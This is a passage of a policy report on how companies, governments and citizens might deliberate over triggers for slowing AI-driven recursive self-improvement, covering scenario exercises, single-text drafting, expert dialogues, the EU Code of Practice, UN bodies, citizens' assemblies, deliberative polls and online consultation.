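Scenario exercises make people decide questions they have only discussed. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the senior officials who would advise the US president on a crisis involving frontier AI. The national security adviser leads the meeting, the officials discuss options their staffs have prepared, and the group recommends one to the president. A participant who has long urged companies to "act responsibly" then has to say whether to halt a particular training run, and may find that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to halt it.

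In the Anthropic Institute's May 2026 research agenda, Anthropic (2026) asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and what kind of exercise would really test the leaders and boards of AI companies as well as governments. RAND's format tests only the government. The first signs of recursive self-improvement would probably appear inside a company, so an exercise should make a board act before any official knows. When it launched the institute, Anthropic asked who should be told if recursive self-improvement begins. An exercise can give each team ten minutes to answer that question by listing whom they would call. The agenda also raises the possibility of crisis lines between companies, or between a company and a state, and the teams' lists would show where one is missing.

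Scenario writers can easily build their own conclusions into the story. If it ends in disaster because a company waited, players learn that waiting is bad. Decisions in an exercise also cost no money, so a chief executive who halts training there may not do so when it would cost a billion dollars. Organisers should treat the results as a list of gaps in procedure, not as a forecast. Outside facilitators can help keep the host from steering the discussion. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight body, for example, ran two of the breakout groups at the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), which the Canadian think tank CIGI produced.

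After the exercise, the group needs a draft to discuss. If each side brings its own, people defend their wording and trade concessions. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators avoided this by writing a single text and asking Egypt and Israel only to criticise it. They went through about 23 drafts in thirteen days before asking either side for a yes or no. In talks on a trigger for slowing AI development, a neutral drafter might start with "Developers should slow down when AI leads most of their research." An engineer might object that nobody can measure "leads", and a union official might say that "slow down" could mean a week. The drafter would then revise the text to address both objections, without either person having to propose an alternative or make a concession.

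The method gives the drafter a lot of power, because they decide which criticisms count. Publishing every version, with a short note on each change, lets others check how the drafter used that power.

Even a well-drafted text will not satisfy everyone. If a forum requires unanimity, its least willing member limits what it can recommend. It is better to let participants dissent from particular clauses, giving their reason and the change that would satisfy them. A negotiator learns much more from "We accept the threshold but not the adjudicator" than from a unanimous sentence about responsible development. The drafter should collect dissents only after the last revision, or participants will start writing them instead of looking for wording they can accept.

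### Two days on one trigger

Suppose 24 members of the larger forum meet to answer the question "What evidence should trigger a slowdown in automated AI research?" Three weeks before the meeting, each member receives an eight-page briefing taken from the evidence file, with four candidate triggers raised in the interviews.

| Time | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Two specialists who disagree present the evidence and take questions | A list of disputed facts |
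| Day 1, afternoon | Teams playing a company's board, its main rival and a regulator respond to the same news | Each team's decision and the information it lacked |
| Day 1, evening | The drafter writes one page | Version 1 |
| Day 2, morning | Mixed groups of six criticise the text, and the drafter revises it twice | Version 3 |
| Day 2, afternoon | Members vote on each clause and write dissents | The final text |
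| Two weeks later | The secretariat publishes the result | A public document with a date for replies |

In the exercise, an evaluator could report that the company is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. These are METR's real figures for Anthropic. The draft trigger might require a developer to slow down once it is progressing at twice its earlier pace. Nearly everyone could accept this wording and still disagree about whether the company has to act.

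A developer would probably want evaluators to be almost certain that the pace had doubled, which means waiting until the lower end of the range reaches 2. If the range kept the same proportions, the central estimate would then be about 2.5 (2 × 1.9 ÷ 1.5). A campaigner might want to act as soon as a doubling was plausible, when the upper end reaches 2 and the central estimate is only about 1.4 (2 × 1.9 ÷ 2.8). By the campaigner's standard, the company should already have slowed down, but by the developer's it is still well below the threshold. The phrase "twice its earlier pace" doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, so the group has to decide.

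By the second afternoon, the main clause and its dissents might read:

Under one proposed clause, a developer should begin a slowdown when independent evaluators' central estimate of the pace of progress has been at least twice the earlier pace for two quarters in a row. Two developers dissent because a benchmark score can rise without any change in who directs the research. They would accept the clause if evaluators also had to find that AI chose the direction of a major project. Three campaign groups dissent because they think two quarters is too long to wait, but they would accept one quarter.

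Both objections are specific enough for another group to work on. The secretariat should publish them with the vote on each clause, all the drafts and the names of the organisations it has asked to reply. During the two weeks before publication, members may correct their own dissents but not reopen the text. This prevents a company from winning changes in private that it failed to win during the talks.

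### Unofficial talks between experts

Governments that distrust each other often let experts talk first. Diplomats call these unofficial talks "Track 2", or "Track 1.5" when officials also attend in a private capacity. Experts can explore an idea that would look like a concession if a minister proposed it, and officials can hear how the other side reacts while still denying that they offered anything. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in a Canadian village to discuss nuclear weapons. Historians often credit the conferences with helping governments later negotiate the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

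Talks that include both officials and non-officials have a better chance of influencing policy, but participants may be less candid with officials listening. It can also be hard to tell whether talks are really unofficial, since an academic from an authoritarian state may need permission to attend and may have instructions. Those government ties can be useful if the academic reports back to people in power. The official US–China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 gives unofficial groups somewhere to send their proposals.

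For AI, the closest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. The meetings are small and by invitation, last two to four days, and usually produce a short statement that participants sign as individuals. The series began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023.

The signatories at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. One of the red lines they proposed was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Scientists from both countries had thus agreed on a limit to recursive self-improvement more than two years before Anthropic asked for wider discussion of it.

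How much the red line would forbid today depends on the words "approval" and "assistance". A company could satisfy "approval" with a nominal sign-off, but "assistance" requires more. The signatories did not say how much help is enough, so a developer whose models do nearly all the work could argue that it easily complies.

Later statements focused more on enforcing such limits. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for agreements on emergency preparedness, for developers to demonstrate the safety of models that cross certain thresholds, and for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set verifiable red lines. No law or treaty is known to have come from these statements. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but nobody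 has shown that the scientists' red lines led to this promise. The dialogues are good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a text, but much weaker evidence that governments or companies will follow it.

### Mirror life

Scientists have had more success in restraining a technology that does not exist yet. A mirror bacterium would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in known living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and many organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to eat it. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They published a 299-page technical report with the article and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be dangerous.

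The scientists who warned against mirror cells had first discussed the problem privately, and some had a professional interest in building what they now opposed. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Warnings are more credible when they come from people who stand to lose by them, and the long report let other specialists check the reasoning. The talks then widened, with meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025.

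Most of the later disagreement has been about where restraint should begin. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on these molecules, argued in Nature that mirror life is a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back valuable research. AI developers face a similar problem, since tools that speed up ordinary research could also lead to full recursive self-improvement.

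The comparison with mirror bacteria is only partly encouraging. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, few laboratories were working towards them and no company depended on them for revenue. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Frontier AI developers also use the intermediate tools every day. The scientists' methods would be easier to copy than their result. A forum could ask researchers who have worked on automating AI research to write the case against completing it, and give critics the full technical argument.

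### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union had a law to support it when it wanted commercial rivals to accept a common text, the Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and the code describes one way to meet them. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. They came from AI companies, universities, civil society and groups representing authors and other copyright holders.

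Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing the most serious risks, reducing them technically and managing them within a company. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants could comment on each in writing. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline.

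The providers of AI models attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged influence. The chairs had a reason to meet the companies, which had to carry out the code and knew which measures were practical. But the separate workshops made it hard for anyone else to tell why the text changed. For example, when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the main list of risks to an optional one, civil society groups objected but had little way of knowing whether the chairs had heard a good argument or given in to pressure. Publishing a summary of each separate meeting, and letting others respond before the next draft, would have helped.

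OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies had a practical reason to sign, since those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The safety chapter includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for risks, but it sets no common threshold at which they must slow down. The chapter would be a useful starting point for a group drafting such a trigger.

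### The United Nations

The UN has split its work on AI between a scientific panel and a political forum. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as country representatives. It assesses evidence in an annual report but does not recommend policies. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and the United States voted against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

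It is unclear what either body has concluded about recursive self-improvement. Neither can tell a company to slow down, and both deal only with non-military AI, so an agency that uses frontier models for cyber operations could claim to be outside their scope. Their annual schedule is also slow for a subject where facts can go out of date in four months. The panel could still help by publishing a shared definition of full recursive self-improvement and a list of evidence that would show it had begun. Governments that distrust both American companies and the American government might accept such a list more readily from the panel than from either of them.

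### What became of Anthropic's conversations

In June 2026 Anthropic promised to hold conversations "in the coming months" and publish what came out of them. A search done for this report found no published results or list of participants. The latest company source it found was a copy of Anthropic's *Announcements* page dated 11 November 2026, where the newest entries concern its share offering, new models and scientific partnerships. The search may have missed something, and Anthropic may have held talks privately or still be writing them up. But the public cannot yet tell who was consulted or whether anyone changed the company's mind.

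Anthropic has published other data that could inform such talks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* states that the company reported in September having more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The company also said that 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to safety monitoring. These figures are useful evidence, but they are the company's own measurements and did not come from a discussion with outsiders.

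Jack Clark, who heads the institute, has also discussed the subject in public, including in a live interview in Manhattan that Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark* introduces. An interview lets an audience hear his views but not help form them. Separately, Anthropic has been talking to philosophers, clergy, lawyers, psychologists and civic leaders, and hopes the conversations will inform the values it trains Claude to have. Those talks concern how Claude should behave, not whether it should build its successor, so an account of them would not fulfil the June promise.

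Anthropic plans to publish a Public Benefit Report every year. In the foreword to the 2026 report, co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work (Anthropic, 2026). For the conversations, that would mean publishing at least the dates, the organisations that took part, the points they disagreed on and anything Anthropic changed as a result. The company could do this without attributing remarks to anyone. It has reason to do so soon, because Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he sees a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

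### How to tell when talks are failing

Participants in talks can mistake vague consensus for success. In January 2025 the non-profit Fathom brought together 180 leaders from government, business, universities and civil society for several days in Virginia. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025* (2025) describes particularly strong support for two ideas, that the United States must lead the world in AI and that society needs AI literacy and education. Hardly any company would have to change its plans to agree with either. That was a reasonable result for workshops that covered many subjects and were not meant to produce a trigger, but it would be a poor one for talks on a slowdown. A facilitator can test a draft by asking each participant what their organisation would immediately do differently if everyone signed it, and can send the draft back for more work if nobody has an answer.

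The same question shows whether decision-makers are missing. A representative who can only promise to "take it back to the team" may still contribute knowledge, but organisers cannot learn what companies would accept from a session full of such people. Chief executives could each send a deputy with written authority to state the company's position, and come themselves only for the last hour of the two days, to hear the dissents.

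Private drafting by the strongest party is harder to detect, because the others may not know that another text exists. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Mowshowitz describes as a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, became public through a leak. Companies often draft legislation, and there is nothing improper about that. But in a forum, a company that arrives with polished legal wording can set the terms while everyone else is still reading. The secretariat should ask participants for any draft they are circulating to legislators and publish it alongside the forum's own.

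Talks can also include the right people and produce a specific text, but have no effect because nobody replies to it. An open refusal is better than no reply. When Meta declined to sign the EU's code in July 2025, it said publicly that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Regulators and critics could examine those claims, and other companies could decide whether they agreed.

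## Running citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Companies, officials and campaigners can agree on a trigger without knowing whether the public would accept the risks it leaves in place. The two main ways to find out are a citizens' assembly, whose members write recommendations together over several days or weekends, and a deliberative poll, which records each participant's opinion before and after they learn about the subject.

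In 2004, British Columbia ran one of the first modern citizens' assemblies, asking 160 residents whether the province should change its voting system. The assembly's records are unusually complete, and its members had to master material that most voters never see.

### From the mandate to the official reply

An assembly needs a mandate that sets out what the members must decide, by when, and what will happen to their answer. British Columbia's members had until 15 December 2004 to recommend keeping the existing voting system or adopting another. If they recommended a change, the government would hold a referendum the following May. Ratner, who observed the sessions, records in *British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly* that the change would need 60% of the vote, plus a majority in at least 60% of districts. Members still worried that politicians would ignore them, and the chair assured them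 that every provincial party would carry out the change if voters approved it. Members of an assembly on recursive self-improvement would need to know which ministry, regulator or company will reply to them, and how soon.

Organisers usually recruit members through two lotteries. They first write to thousands of people picked at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer. The second draw uses stratified selection, which fixes the number of seats for each group (such as women under 25) so that the assembly resembles the population.

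Payment and practical help let people attend who otherwise could not. British Columbia paid 150 Canadian dollars per meeting day and covered travel, hotels and childcare. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), a report by Belgium's EU Council presidency on a citizens' panel on AI, gives a fee of €320 for three weekends, or about €53 a day. At that rate, someone who gave up paid weekend shifts to attend would probably have lost money.

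Members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly spent six weekends on lectures and discussion. They then held 50 public hearings, received 1,603 written submissions and deliberated through the autumn. The whole process took 11 months. An assembly on recursive self-improvement that had to report within six months would have about half that time. It could save time by starting from a common evidence file, but members would still need to question the people who produced it. Small groups should write the questions, because in a full session the most confident speakers tend to ask them.

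After each lecture, British Columbia's members split into 12 groups of 10 to 15 people, which the organisers reshuffled every weekend. According to *Making Every Vote Count*, the Citizens' Assembly's technical report on the process, a graduate student in political science ran each group, made sure that everyone took part and answered factual questions. Answering questions is risky on a disputed subject because the facilitator can slant the facts, so an assembly on AI should give that job to someone else. Members also need privacy. The organisers closed the seminar rooms to observers after some members complained about those sitting in on two of the groups, one of whom had allegedly laughed at what members said.

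A Swiss assembly on AI offers a good model for drafting recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how members identified eight clusters of issues, cut them to five and gave each to a working group. The whole assembly then debated the proposals and edited the final wording on a large screen. Belgium's panel voted on each of its nine messages separately and published the reasons members gave for abstaining or voting against. Separate votes are more useful to a government than one vote on a whole report because they show which recommendations have weak support.

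### How many letters to send

British Columbia sent 23,034 letters and got 1,715 volunteers, or 7.4%. At that rate, recruiting ten volunteers for each seat in an assembly of 100 would take about 13,400 letters (1,000 ÷ 0.0745).

That would probably be too few, because many volunteers drop out when they learn what the job involves. British Columbia invited 1,441 of its volunteers to local meetings. Only 964 came, and 50 of them withdrew after hearing what serving would require, which left 914, or 63% of those invited. To have ten people per seat who still want to serve after these meetings, organisers would need to send about 21,200 letters (13,400 ÷ 0.63).

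Response rates also vary by group. In British Columbia, only 4% of people over 70 who received a letter volunteered. If that age group were due 14 of the 100 seats, finding 140 volunteers (ten per seat) would take about 3,500 letters, but the group's proportional share of a 13,400-letter mailing would be only about 1,900. The Citizens' Assembly staff had to send second and third batches at the last minute and concluded that they should have sent more letters at the start.

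Recruiting may be harder when the subject is AI. Belgium's panel got 1,170 volunteers from 16,200 letters (7.2%), which is close to British Columbia's rate, but in Switzerland only 177 of the 7,000 people invited by letter were willing and available for all four days (2.5%). At the Swiss rate, getting 1,000 volunteers would take nearly 40,000 letters. The Swiss organisers blamed short deadlines and a technical subject that may have put some people off. An organiser who plans for 7% and gets 2.5% would have only three or four volunteers per seat, and probably none in some groups.

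### Balancing opinions about AI

A stratified draw balances only the characteristics that organisers build into it. British Columbia balanced age, sex and district, and its draw produced no Aboriginal members, although the original sample had included several Aboriginal people. The provincial cabinet had to approve two extra seats.

Opinions on AI present a similar problem, since people who feel strongly about the subject may be more willing to volunteer. In the Swiss survey, 31% of respondents felt negative about AI's impact on society. If such people were twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else of the same age, sex and education, they would make up 47% of volunteers (62 ÷ 131). A draw that balanced those three characteristics perfectly would still give them about 47 of 100 seats. If enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer, the assembly would lean the other way while still matching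 the population on age, sex and education.

The Swiss organisers measured some of this "volunteer effect". People on the political right made up 11.2% of survey respondents but 6.8% of those willing to attend. The organisers therefore added political self-placement to the criteria for the draw, which raised the share to 8.1% among the 37 members who stated a position. They had also asked about attitudes to AI but did not list these among their criteria.

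An assembly on recursive self-improvement should select members partly by their attitudes to AI. The reply form could ask whether companies should develop more powerful AI faster, at the present pace, more slowly or not at all, and organisers could fill seats in proportion to the answers in a separate national survey. Climate Assembly UK did something similar in 2020, using a question about concern over climate change. The national survey needs a high response rate, because if only a tenth of people answer, as in Switzerland, its respondents will be self-selected too. Even with a good survey, one question about AI will not correct for the absence of people who throw the invitation away because they distrust the government that sent it.

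### How a deliberative poll differs

James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing material, and have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating, to show how much opinion would have changed anyway. Participants answer in private and don't have to agree on a text, so they face less pressure to go along with the group.

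A poll also uses more people than an assembly. With a truly random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for an assembly of 100. Most polls fall short of a truly random sample because people drop out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a poll on AI in which only 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. If the people who leave think differently from those who stay, the average can shift even if nobody changes their mind.

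A deliberative poll works better when the options already exist and a government wants to know how informed opinion divides between them. For example, it could measure support for giving a company, a regulator or a legislature the power to extend a pause. An assembly works better when somebody still has to work out the options, since a questionnaire can't record support for a condition that nobody thought to include. Using both would make sense. An assembly could write conditions for allowing AI to direct its own development, and a poll of 1,000 other people could show whether those who learn about the subject separately would accept them.

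### What people have deliberated about AI so far

Several processes have asked ordinary people about AI, mostly about using it or about its effects on society.

| Process | Participants | Design | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Deliberative poll | How chatbots should behave |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people | Three weekends | AI's future in the EU |
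| US national poll, October 2025 | 202 people nationwide and 52 in Colorado | Deliberative poll with control groups | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 people | Four days | AI in society |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Deliberative poll | AI agents |

Belgium's panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, a human to be "in the loop", and the EU to lead on global agreements. Its members' average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. According to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the organisers presented the results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024. It is hard to identify any policy that changed as a result, and EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act two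 months before the panel first met.

Stanford ran the three polls in the table. Meta's 2023 forum, whose sample Sulots describes, asked about chatbots in two online sessions. Democracy Technologies reports that one covered how chatbots should give advice and the other how they should interact with people. Most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. The US national poll asked about public policy rather than a company's products, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the Colorado law covers predictive systems used to make decisions, not generative AI.

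The Industry-Wide Forum brought Meta together with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) repeats the findings but names no product or policy that Meta changed because of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not listed as partners, so the forum set no precedent for three of the companies that matter most to recursive self-improvement.

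The Swiss assembly came closest to addressing full recursive self-improvement. In the preamble to their proposals, members opposed letting AI make decisions in their place and called for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity" of AI systems. That principle seems to rule out AI that directs the development of its successor, but nobody appears to have asked members about such AI, and none of their 20 proposals mentions it. The proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for human-made work and a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs.

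We found no citizens' assembly or deliberative poll on recursive self-improvement, though we may have missed a small or recent one. On AI more broadly, 99 people attended a one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh in spring 2026, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a citizens' assembly as a next step.

### A question that lay people could answer

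An assembly on recursive self-improvement could start with the convener's question about conditions, put in plainer words:

"AI companies already use AI to help build new AI. One day, AI systems might plan and build their own successors without people directing the work. Should anyone be allowed to develop AI this way? If so, what conditions would have to be met first, and who should decide whether they have been met?"

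Members can answer this question without knowing how to train a model or guessing when full recursive self-improvement might happen. The opening sentence excludes today's use of AI as an aid, so that members who answer "no" are not also rejecting that use. Organisers should try the wording on about twenty people, ask them to explain it back, and redraft it if several think it is about chatbots writing computer code.

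A deliberative poll would need closed questions, including some about trade-offs. One might read, "Would you accept new medicines arriving two years later if this cut the chance of losing control of AI from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100?" Experts disagree widely about these chances, so giving every participant the same numbers would suggest false precision. The organisers could instead randomly assign different numbers to different participants. If support for the delay barely changes whether the initial risk is 2 in 100 or 20 in 100, people are probably responding to the idea of losing control and not to its probability, which a government should know before it quotes the result.

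### Whether the subject is too technical

British Columbia's assembly is good evidence that lay people can handle difficult material if they have enough time. Its members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, a voting system in which ballots for a winning candidate partly transfer to voters' next choices. If a candidate needs 10,000 votes and gets 12,500, for example, each ballot transfers at a value of 0.2, which is the 2,500 surplus votes divided by the 12,500 total.

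Ratner describes a group that, on the first weekend, found a lecture daunting, complained about "theoretical chit-chat" and wished the textbook had come sooner. By the third week, the question periods and small groups usually cleared up such confusion. Reaching that point took three weekends, while the whole Swiss assembly on AI lasted two.

AI is also a harder subject than voting systems in some respects, because the facts about automated AI research are partly secret and soon out of date. Some members of Belgium's panel thought they knew too little about the economics of AI to say much about it, and one abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had been unable to contribute much to the debate.

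These limits affect some tasks more than others. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, likewise leaves judgements about acceptable risk to assemblies, but considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. An assembly could also limit in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they complied. For recursive self-improvement, members might decide that a regulator may halt a training run for 30 days without a court order but must publish its reasons within a week. After a halt, engineers would determine what the model had done, and members could return to judge whether the regulator had acted properly.

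### Whether organisers can steer the result

The evidence that organisers can steer an assembly is stronger, and some of it comes from Belgium's panel on AI, which Petit and Oleart (2026) observed and discuss in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which excluded the question of whether it should develop at all. They gave members no initial briefing but shared a list of books and films that included works by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI division. When a participant asked why a session on AI in defence had left out Israel's use of it, a moderator cut the question short, though the expert later briefly addressed it. The panel heard from more than 40 experts, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unionists or critical digital-rights groups among them.

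The most serious allegation is that the organisers changed the speakers for the final weekend. Petit and Oleart report that they did this to "re-balance" the panel, because they worried that members had become too critical of AI in the early sessions. The panel's rise in trust could therefore be a result of learning, the choice of speakers, or both. These effects can't be separated because there was no control group and no second panel that heard different speakers.

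Petit and Oleart also argue that the panel served to build support for existing EU policy. That is harder to prove, because members may have sincerely agreed with the policy. An announcement by the Brussels Press Club is also evidence against it, as it describes a gap between the members' concerns and the AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. The organisers skipped the briefing because they thought a formal introduction to AI would impose a framework on the discussion. But members' first impressions then came largely from demonstrations of 15 AI applications, which are also a kind of framing.

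The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly, one of the centre's professors gave the introductory lecture, and one of the assembly's proposals asks for long-term funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The proposal and the rating may not be due to EPFL's influence, because respondents to the survey before the assembly already trusted universities far more than companies to develop AI responsibly. Still, participants' satisfaction is a poor test of independence. If Anthropic hosted an assembly whose members praised its fairness and recommended more funding for Anthropic's safety research, few people would find the praise reassuring.

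Citizens' assemblies don't always recommend what might suit their organisers. British Columbia's governing party had just won 77 of 79 seats with 57% of the vote, yet the assembly it created recommended replacing the electoral system that had produced this result. The assembly was harder to steer because the legislature had unanimously approved it, its mandate let members keep the old system or choose a new one, and its hearings brought in outside views.

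Organisers of an assembly on recursive self-improvement should hold witnesses to the same disclosure rules as forum members and let the assembly vote on any change to the published witness list. Two assemblies could also run at once on the same question, with different organisers and witnesses. If both wanted a legislature to decide when AI may direct its own development, it would be hard to claim that either set of organisers had produced the result. If they disagreed, the government would at least know that the answer depends on who briefs the members. The second assembly would roughly double the cost, which seems reasonable for a decision this important.

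### What became of France's 149 proposals

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is the usual example of a government that failed to keep its promise to an assembly. Its 150 members met between October 2019 and June 2020 to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The members made 149 proposals, and in June 2020 he accepted all but three.

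Counts of how many proposals the government adopted differ widely. Ministers later said that the government had carried out, or was carrying out, around 100 of them in whole or in part. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in March 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged. When the members met in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken account of their proposals.

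Much of the difference comes from how people count proposals that the government weakened. The members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in less than four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. A minister and a member of the convention can honestly disagree about whether the government adopted this proposal or broke its promise.

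The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose an assembly recommended that developers wait 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and the government chose 14 days. To prevent an argument over whether the government had accepted the advice, the mandate should require it to mark each recommendation "accepted unchanged", "accepted with these changes" or "rejected", and to give reasons for the last two. France's experience also suggests that leaders should promise less. The president could not keep his "without filter" promise alone, because parliament was free to amend the law.

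Data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, give a more favourable picture. Its 2020 study covered 289 deliberative processes but had information on implementation for only 55. In 42 of these (76%), public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in six they had carried out none. The 76% figure may be too high, because authorities are probably more willing to report what they did than what they ignored. The rate for all 289 processes could be anywhere from about 15%, if every missing case were a failure, to about 95%, if every one were a success. Many of the processes also dealt with local matters such as planning, on which a council can act without confronting some of the world's richest companies. The OECD had counted 733 assemblies by 2023, which shows that the method is spreading but not how often governments follow the advice.

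Referendums make an assembly harder to ignore but do not guarantee that its proposals pass. Irish voters repealed Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion in 2018 after an assembly had recommended changing it. In British Columbia, 57.7% voted for the assembly's proposal in 2005, just short of the required 60%, and support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. The government kept its promise both times. Referendums also let the rest of the public decide. This partly answers the political theorist Cristina Lafont's objection, cited by Petit and Oleart, that assemblies expect everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lottery. However, a referendum would be slow for a subject like recursive self-improvement, and voters in one country could not bind developers in another.

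### A council to choose model constitutions

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving a lottery-selected council of 100 Americans real influence over AI companies. The council would choose three model constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its AI to follow. The federal government would then buy AI only from developers whose models followed one of the three.

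Council members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would consider constitutions submitted by AI companies, non-profits and universities, and by members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures, but would not write their own. The federal agency CAISI would analyse the submissions, test how models trained on them behave and call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies willing to give up federal contracts could ignore the council.

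The proposal's main advantage over every AI process in the table above is its link to federal purchasing, because a company that ignored the council would lose business. The task is also realistic for lay people, who would have expert help in comparing finished documents. A standing council would save time as well, because its members would already be briefed when something changed.

However, the plan gives CAISI a good deal of power. It would probably play a central part in preparing the training material, analysing the options and deciding when to suggest amendments. Experts from government and industry would compile the material, and companies would supply some of the constitutions. If the leading companies submitted similar documents, the council might have little choice. Belgium's panel shows how much the selection of experts can matter even over three weekends, and it could matter more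 over two years. An independent body should write the training material, and the council should be able to reject all the submissions and ask for new ones.

Two years is also a long time for a constitution to remain in force. At the current doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 64-fold in that time. Frazier allows for reviews in between, but only CAISI could start one. Letting, say, 20 council members call a meeting would make the council less dependent on CAISI.

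The biggest limitation of Frazier's proposal for recursive self-improvement is that a constitution governs how a model behaves, not what a company does with it. A developer could sell the government a model that follows an approved constitution while an unreleased model designs its own successor. Frazier did not write the proposal for this problem, but a small change would make it more relevant. The council could also set conditions on how suppliers develop AI, such as requiring that people direct the work on each new model. The government would then have to check what happens inside the company, which is much harder than testing a model it has bought.

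## Consulting large and international publics online

Frazier's council would have 100 members, all American, but full recursive self-improvement would affect people everywhere. Online consultation can reach thousands of people in many countries for much less than an assembly costs, though most of them will give the subject far less thought than assembly members would. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 consultations on Polis, one of the best-known tools, and found that the median participant cast about 30 votes in four minutes and did not come back.

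### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is open-source software that dates from 2012. A convener posts a topic with some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to each other, which limits trolling, but they can add short statements for others to vote on.

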